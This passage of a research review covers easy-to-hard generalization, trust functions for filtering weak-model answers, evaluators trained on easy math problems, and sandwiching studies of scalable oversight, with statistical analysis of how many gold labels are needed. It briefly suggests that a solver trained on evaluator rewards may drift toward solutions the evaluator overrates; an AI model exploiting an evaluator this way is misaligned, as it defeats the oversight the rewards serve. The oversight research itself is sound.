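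Transfer got weaker as the difference in difficulty grew. For college questions, high-school examples recovered 97% of the gap, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. The first drop may not be entirely due to difficulty, because the college and high-school questions come from MMLU and the others from ARC. The drop from eighth to third grade does not involve a change of dataset. Model size made little difference. On MMLU, the share of the gap recovered was close to 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

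Easy training data can be better than hard data if the hard labels contain more mistakes. When Hase and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MMLU with wrong labels on 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, the easy questions produced the more accurate classifiers on college questions. The easy data also usually did better when hard labels cost twice as much. For choosing between models, however, a few hard labels with a 20% error rate can be far more useful than the same number of error-free easy ones, because the hard labels come from items on which the models differ.

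Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has instead of teaching it new skills. To test whether the examples only teach the answer format, they used trivially simple questions in the same format. Performance still depended on how hard the examples were, so format alone doesn't explain the results. They could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining, which would make transfer look easier than it is. All of their hard questions have answers that people know, so their results may not apply to problems that nobody can solve yet.

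### Predicting which weak answers are right

The third possibility is to use easy items to learn when the supervisor is wrong. A corruption matrix estimated on easy items would miss most of the errors on hard ones, so the method needs a sign of error that is visible in each answer and looks similar on easy and hard items.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look for such a sign inside the weak model:

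1. Let the weak model answer questions whose correct answers are known, and record its internal state at the end of each answer.
2. Train a small network, the trust function, to predict from this state whether the answer is correct.
3. Let the weak model answer the target questions, and use the trust function to score its answers.
4. Train the student on the answers with the highest scores.

In their main mathematics experiment, they trained the trust function on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and applied it to Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems. They then trained the students with reinforcement learning on the selected problems and tested them on AIME, another mathematics competition. All models were from the Qwen3 family. The table gives the students' accuracy on AIME.

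| Weak model and student | No training | Sampled weak answers | Most trusted weak answers | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B and 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| 1.7B and 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| 4B and 8B | 18.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| 8B and 8B | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

Training on the most trusted answers recovered 89% to 93% of the gain from true labels. But training on sampled answers from the weak model recovered 73% to 85%, so the trust function added only 0.6 to 2.4 points of accuracy. The sampling took the weak model's true accuracy at each difficulty level into account, so it was not purely random.

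The difference may be small partly because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards in reinforcement learning are spurious. Uzunoğlu and colleagues address this with a second experiment, in which Gemma3-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, which has less of this tendency. They trained the trust function on GSM8k's grade-school problems and used it to select 500 of Gemma's answers to MATH problems. Without training, the student solved 45.8% of the test problems. Training on randomly sampled weak answers lowered this to 43.0%, while training on the selected answers raised it to 51.1% and training on true labels raised it to 51.7%. This is stronger evidence for trust functions than the Qwen results, because here the randomly sampled answers made the student worse.

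The trust function mostly left out the hardest problems rather than making the weak model a good supervisor on them. With Qwen3-1.7B as the weak model, it kept answers to 71% of the easiest Omni-MATH problems but under 3% of those in the two hardest groups (51 out of 1,847), and about ten of these 51 were right. With the two larger weak models, it kept 110 to 157 answers in the hardest groups, and a little under half were right. So the students improved on AIME after training mainly on easier problems, much as in the experiments by Hase and colleagues.

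#### How small the labeled set was

The lay summary of *Trust Functions* describes the labeled set as small. For the Qwen experiments, it was the MATH training set of about 7,500 problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also calibrated the scores on the MATH test set, which adds as many as 5,000 labeled problems. For general-knowledge questions, they had about 100,000 labeled examples.

The experiments with smaller sets used only chess puzzles. The table reports AUC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher trust score than a random wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5.

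| Labeled chess puzzles | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

A hundred labels were therefore enough for a useful but unreliable score. However, the test puzzles were the same kind as the training puzzles, and the experiment did not measure how well a student would do after training on the selected answers. It does not establish the minimum number of labels needed for transfer from easy to hard problems.

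If experts could have labeled the target problems, that would have been a more efficient use of their time than labeling easier ones. The students in the last column of the Qwen table trained on true labels for the target problems, with as many examples as the students trained on trusted answers (apparently about 420 to 560). They did slightly better than those students, whose training also depended on at least 7,500 labels on easier problems. Similarly, in the Llama experiment, training on 500 true MATH labels worked a little better than using a trust function trained on thousands of GSM8k problems. Trust functions are therefore useful mainly when easy labels already exist or hard ones are unobtainable.

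#### When the task format changes

A trust function trained on chess puzzles was almost useless for multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.56. One trained on MMLU had an average AUC of 0.92 on five other multiple-choice datasets, higher than the 0.82 from training on each dataset's own questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's larger number of labels.

Another possible explanation is that some of the test questions were also in the labeled set. With Qwen3-0.6B as the weak model, the AUC was at least 0.997 on three of the datasets, which is close enough to perfect to suggest overlap, but only 0.85 and 0.76 on the other two. If there was overlap, the two lower numbers better indicate how well trust scores transfer to new questions in the same format.

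### An evaluator trained on easy mathematics

A trust function judges the weak model's answers before the student trains on them, but an evaluator can instead judge the solutions of the model people want to use. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a model that learned to check easy solutions may still be able to check harder ones.

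Sun and colleagues used MATH, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained both the solver and the evaluator only on easy problems with known solutions. Roughly 5,200 of their 11,500 training problems were easy, based on the mix of levels they describe. One kind of evaluator predicts whether the final answer is correct, another whether each step is correct, and a third does both.

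The simplest use of an evaluator is a weighted vote. The solver writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores each one, and the vote selects the final answer whose solutions have the highest total score. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set with all five difficulty levels. A plain majority vote over 256 solutions from a solver of the same size reached at most 46%. The weighted vote beat the majority vote by more on hard problems than on easy ones.

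The same approach worked for programming. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter solver and an evaluator on introductory problems only. On 300 interview-level problems, the solver's single most likely program was fully correct 6.0% of the time. Choosing the program the evaluator scored highest out of 16 raised that to 10.7%. On 100 competition problems, the same change raised the share from 1% to 3%, a difference of two problems.

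An evaluator can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, so the solver can practice on hard problems without known answers. The table compares several ways of training a seven-billion-parameter solver. ReST-EM retrains the solver on its own successful solutions, DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse solutions, and PPO updates it continually as it writes new ones. The columns are for two sources of worked solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath. People labeled the individual steps in PRM800K, while those in MetaMath were labeled automatically. An asterisk marks training that used true answers to hard problems.

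| Training | PRM800K, easy problems | PRM800K, hard problems | MetaMath, easy problems | MetaMath, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| ReST-EM, easy problems | 33.2% | 12.6% | 50.4% | 14.5% |
| ReST-EM, hard problems* | 31.9% | 8.0% | – | – |
| ReST-EM, all problems* | 35.7% | 8.8% | – | – |
| DPO, easy problems | 42.0% | 12.2% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
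| DPO, all problems* | 38.2% | 11.5% | 47.9% | 12.2% |
| DPO, all problems, evaluator for the hard ones | – | – | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| PPO, easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO, hard problems* | 34.0% | 9.2% | – | – |
| PPO, all problems* | 42.0% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 13.4% |
| PPO, all problems, evaluator for the hard ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

PPO with the evaluator did best in both cases, though it tied with DPO on easy problems for MetaMath. Its overall accuracy with MetaMath was 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on problems of all levels. However, most of the improvement over training on worked solutions alone was on easy problems, where accuracy rose by 17 and 10 points, compared with only 2.7 and 1.1 points on hard ones. Judging by the percentages, the test set has about 260 hard problems, so the gains on them amount to seven and three more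 problems solved. With that many problems and 15% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points.

The evaluator's rewards for hard problems did not always help. With MetaMath, adding hard problems scored by the evaluator lowered DPO's accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. An evaluator trained on easy problems can be good enough to choose among finished solutions and still be a risky source of rewards, perhaps because training pushes the solver toward solutions the evaluator overrates.

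### Choosing a method by its score on easy problems

These three studies tested training on easy data, or using an evaluator or trust function trained on easy data. None of them chose settings on easy gold labels and then measured the regret on hard items. But Sun and colleagues report both easy and hard scores for each method, so we can calculate how a method chosen by its easy score would have done on the hard items.

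For PRM800K, PPO with the evaluator was the best of the ten methods on both easy and hard problems. For MetaMath, two of the eight methods tied for first place on both easy and hard problems. Choosing the best method on easy problems therefore gives zero measured regret in both cases, whereas choosing a method at random would have an expected regret of 3.5 points for PRM800K and 1.9 for MetaMath.

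This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it covers only two choices and chance could easily have changed the order of the leading methods on hard problems. The rest of the ranking transferred less well. In the PRM800K results, three methods scored exactly 42.0% on easy problems but between 10.7% and 14.1% on hard ones. Training only on worked solutions ranked last on easy problems in both cases but in the upper half on hard ones. The transfer bound doesn't help here, because it allows a regret of up to 15 points for PRM800K, more than the difference between the best and worst methods on hard problems.

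More importantly, these methods did not use a weak supervisor that makes many more mistakes on hard problems. The invented example with 98% and 60% depends on such a supervisor. The results therefore don't show whether tuning on easy gold labels would give the right stopping time in weak-to-strong training, where a model that is trained for too long copies the supervisor's mistakes.

In all three studies, hard gold labels also influenced some of the settings:

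- Hase and colleagues chose most of their training settings in early experiments on ARC. But they chose how long the model's written reasoning could be by its performance on hard test questions.
- Sun and colleagues used a validation set of 500 problems to decide when to stop reinforcement learning. They drew it from all five levels and don't mention leaving out the hard ones, so it probably included about 270 hard problems with true answers.
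- Uzunoğlu and colleagues used true labels on Omni-MATH to decide how many of the weak answers to keep.

These choices may have only a small effect, but they make the results slightly optimistic for anyone who has no gold labels on hard tasks. The number of answers to keep, for example, is difficult to choose using easy tasks. Even if the half of the answers that a trust function ranks highest is 95% correct on easy problems, the top half on hard problems could be mostly wrong.

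Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that users who don't know how many answers to keep use gold labels from the target task to choose a minimum trust score. They tested this on chess with 3,000 gold labels and a tolerated error rate of 10%, using Hoeffding's inequality to add a safety margin to the measured error rate. The resulting threshold kept 16% of the weak answers, and the true error rate among new answers stayed below 10%.

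About 470 of the 3,000 labeled answers were above the threshold, which gives a margin of roughly five points. This margin is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but they had considered 3,000 thresholds. When they corrected for that, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was 15%, so no threshold met the requirement. They propose comparing only about a hundred thresholds, or choosing the threshold on one part of the labels and checking it on the rest. Choosing even this one setting with a guarantee therefore took thousands of labels from the target task, although far fewer might be enough to choose it well on average.

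Researchers could test selection directly with existing methods. They could take a task with known answers and difficulty ratings, train students on weak labels with many settings, and save their predictions. They could then repeatedly draw 20, 100 or 500 easy gold labels, choose the setting that scores highest on them, and measure its regret on the hard items. Doing the same with 5, 10 or 20 hard labels would show how many easy labels one hard label is worth.

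## Human studies: expert labels in sandwiching designs

Sandwiching is a way to study how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do, using tasks that experts can still check. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task at which the model is better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and researchers compare the result with the judgment of the more capable group. For example, people without medical training could try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, and doctors would judge the advice.

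*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts use an oversight method, such as cross-examining the model or judging a debate between two copies of it, until they are convinced that the model does the task well. Experts then review the outcome and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again.

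Experts take part only at the end of each cycle. Until then, the non-experts can't use the experts' labels, advice or writing on the subject. They therefore can't use gold labels for selection, correction or direct training, or even to decide when they have finished. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the expert likewise evaluates the finished product but has no part in making it.

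One reader of Cotra's proposal worried that the problem would be too easy, because anyone could fine-tune a model on a collection of expert medical advice. This is direct training, which was often the best use of gold labels in the experiments with real weak labels. Cotra wants to exclude it because nobody could do this for a model that knows more than every expert. She hopes that methods developed without expert help will keep working on such models.

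### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in three ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys from existing datasets replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, to learn which of their strategies worked. Showing them the answers breaks the rule on expert labels, but it seems to have had little effect. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second half of the questions.

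The experiment used exam questions from MMLU and reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. The stories in QuALITY are about 5,000 words long and normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes, which made them non-experts on texts they could otherwise have understood. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters.

Each task had five participants, who all answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and then a separate sample of 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues report the average accuracy of individual participants and the accuracy of a vote weighted by each participant's confidence.

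| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with model, vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With 100 questions, the assisted vote has a margin of error of about eight points on MMLU and seven on QuALITY. The margin for the difference between assisted and unassisted votes is larger, about 12 points, because the two samples contained different questions. That difference was 12 points on MMLU, which could just barely be chance, and 36 points on QuALITY, which is far too large to be chance. The average accuracy of individuals on MMLU rose by 18 points, with a margin of error of at most 13 points from the choice of questions.

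These margins don't account for how participants were chosen. The table covers only four people per task because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did much better than the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Including them would have raised the unassisted average to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, so excluding them makes sense, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it creates a selection effect. Another option is to choose questions that are unfamiliar to the participants. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right only about 48% of the time before the debates began.

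The experiment also suggests that the non-experts' confidence is a poor signal of when to end the inner loop. When the vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

### Revising a method is selection

The rule on expert labels does not stop researchers from tuning on them in the outer loop. Each time they revise the oversight method after seeing the experts' verdicts, they use the same gold set to choose between methods. Suppose they test five versions on the same 100 questions, all with a true accuracy of 75%, and for any two versions, exactly one is right on 30% of questions. The best version will then seem about 4.5 points better than the first on average, even though it is no more accurate. Bowman and colleagues piloted their experiment extensively, so they used only the two datasets' validation sets and left the test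 sets untouched.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used a much larger gold set in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The gold set had 1,918 sentences labeled by what they call high-quality human raters. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of ordinary raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the raters' vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

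The improvement of 1.6 points comes from about 30 sentences. It is statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test doesn't account for how Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold. They picked it from the few thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the same gold labels, so the improvement is probably a little overstated. The bias can't be very large, since a range of other thresholds also did better than the AI alone.

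An oversight method that works well at first can also become less effective as human supervisors gain experience. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of AI assistance for raters and found that showing only search results and quoted evidence worked best at first. As the raters gained practice, this stopped helping, and forms of assistance that steered them toward a verdict became harmful. Anyone who uses gold labels to choose an oversight method may therefore need to test again with new labels once the supervisors have more experience.

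### More participants do not replace gold labels

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies using two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions from a pool of 192 after questioning a chatbot. Half first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. That half was 73% accurate (95% interval 69% to 77%), compared with 69% (65% to 73%) for the others. The four-point difference has a margin of error of nearly six points, and neither group did better than the chatbot alone.

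The arguments did help on questions the chatbot got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Average accuracy can hide such an effect. If one method is 20 percentage points more accurate than another where the AI is wrong and equally accurate elsewhere, it gains five points overall with an AI that errs on 25% of questions, but only one point with an AI that errs on 5%. Suppose exactly one of the two methods is right on 40% of the questions the AI gets wrong. Keeping the chance of choosing the worse method at 5% then takes about 27 of those questions with either AI. Finding them takes about 105 randomly chosen questions with the weaker AI and 540 with the stronger one. More accurate models therefore require larger gold sets, unless researchers can find the AI's mistakes another way.

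In the second study, 106 freelancers answered the same 48 questions, which had expert-verified answers. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of research questions from GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. The difference is uncertain by about two points, based on the variation between participants.

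That margin is valid only for these 48 questions. The study scored about 5,000 answers against 48 gold labels. If the list's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for new questions of the same kind is nearly five points, and it would stay above four even with an unlimited number of participants. Spreading the same number of answers over 96 questions would reduce it to about 3.6 points. At $17.50 per answer, the freelancers cost at least $89,000, so verifying another 48 questions might have been a relatively cheap way to make the study more informative.

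Recchia and colleagues also changed the instructions and the pay partway through the second study, much like a revision in the outer loop. Participants with the list did significantly worse than those without it in the first wave (72% compared with 74%) and slightly better in the second (75% compared with 74%). The list's effect improved by three or four points between waves, but the standard error of that change is about two points, so it could be due to chance rather than to these changes in the study.

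### How many questions separate two methods

Suppose one oversight method leads to 75% accuracy and another to 70%. Hard questions tend to be hard with either method, so exactly one method would plausibly be right on about 30% of questions, compared with 40% if their errors were independent. With the 30% figure, the formula for paired comparisons gives about 320 questions for a 5% chance of choosing the worse method.

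This ignores the possibility that one method happened to get better participants. Suppose m people use each method and share the n questions equally, so that each question gets one answer per method. If people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, then

SE of the difference ≈ √((q − g²)/n + 2s²/m)

where q is the 30% and g is the gap of five points. More questions reduce only the first term.

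In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, individual scores had a standard deviation of four to six points among people who saw GPT-4's answers. Among the ten people who worked without AI, scores ranged from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Some of this variation is luck, so the table uses true standard deviations of five and ten points. It shows how many gold-labeled questions are needed to keep the chance of choosing the worse method at 5%.

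| Participants per method | Questions if s is 5 points | Questions if s is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 10 | 700 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 440 | No number is enough |
| 50 | 360 | 570 |
| 100 | 340 | 410 |

Gold labels therefore can't make up for having too few participants. Having the same people use both methods on different questions, as in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, helps because differences in general ability then cancel. Some people will still benefit more from a method than others do. People may also apply what they learned with the first method to the second, so half of them should start with each method.

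As before, researchers need far fewer labels to keep regret low than to establish a difference between the methods. With 100 questions, 20 participants per method and a standard deviation of five points, they would choose the worse method about 19% of the time, and their expected regret would be just under one point. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, they would need about 930 questions, even if all participants were equally able.

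### Errors in the gold labels

The calculations so far assume that the gold labels are correct, but even widely used datasets can have wrong labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests an inexpensive automated judge called JEV on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers. On 240 answers that people rechecked, JEV had disagreed with the original labels 30 times and GPT-6 32 times. After the labels were corrected, only 10 of JEV's apparent errors and 4 of GPT-6's remained. The original labels had made the two judges look about equally good, although GPT-6 was better.

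Suppose a task has two possible answers and each gold label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the question or the methods' answers. The measured gap between two methods is then 1 − 2e times the true gap, by Toner and Storkey's formula for noisy labels. The share of questions on which the methods differ stays the same, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)². With 10% errors, a true gap of five points is measured as four, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many labels. In the example without variation between participants, the number of questions needed rises from 320 to about 400 with 5% errors, 505 with 10% and 900 with 20%.

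Having three experts vote on each label would reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8%, if their mistakes were independent. The comparison would then take about 360 questions instead of 505, but 1,080 expert labels instead of 505. This is worthwhile only if the participants' time is expensive compared with the experts'. As in other paired comparisons, the experts need to check only the questions where the two methods give different answers.

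Gold errors do much more damage if they coincide with the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is wrong on 25% of questions. People correctly overrule it on 10% of all questions with method A and on 5% with method B. The methods give the same answers otherwise, so A is five points better. Now suppose the experts learned from the same outdated textbook as the AI and share half of its mistakes, including half of those people catch with each method. When answers are scored against the experts' labels, half of the corrections raise a method's score and the other half lower it, so A and B get the same expected score.

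In this example, only 12.5% of the gold labels are wrong. If errors at that rate were independent of the AI's, they would reduce A's measured lead over B from 5 points to 3.75. If the experts shared 60% of the AI's mistakes, method B would score one point higher than A, and a larger gold set would only make researchers more confident in the wrong choice. A vote among experts who share the mistake wouldn't help either.

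Shared errors can also arise when experts see the AI's answer before giving their own. Recchia and colleagues found that participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The participants were not experts in the subject, and experts may be less susceptible. Still, it is safer to collect gold labels before the experts see any model output.

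If researchers recheck only the labels that the AI contradicts, they will miss every mistake it shares with the experts. They should also recheck a random sample of the labels that the AI agrees with, using experts who rely on different sources.
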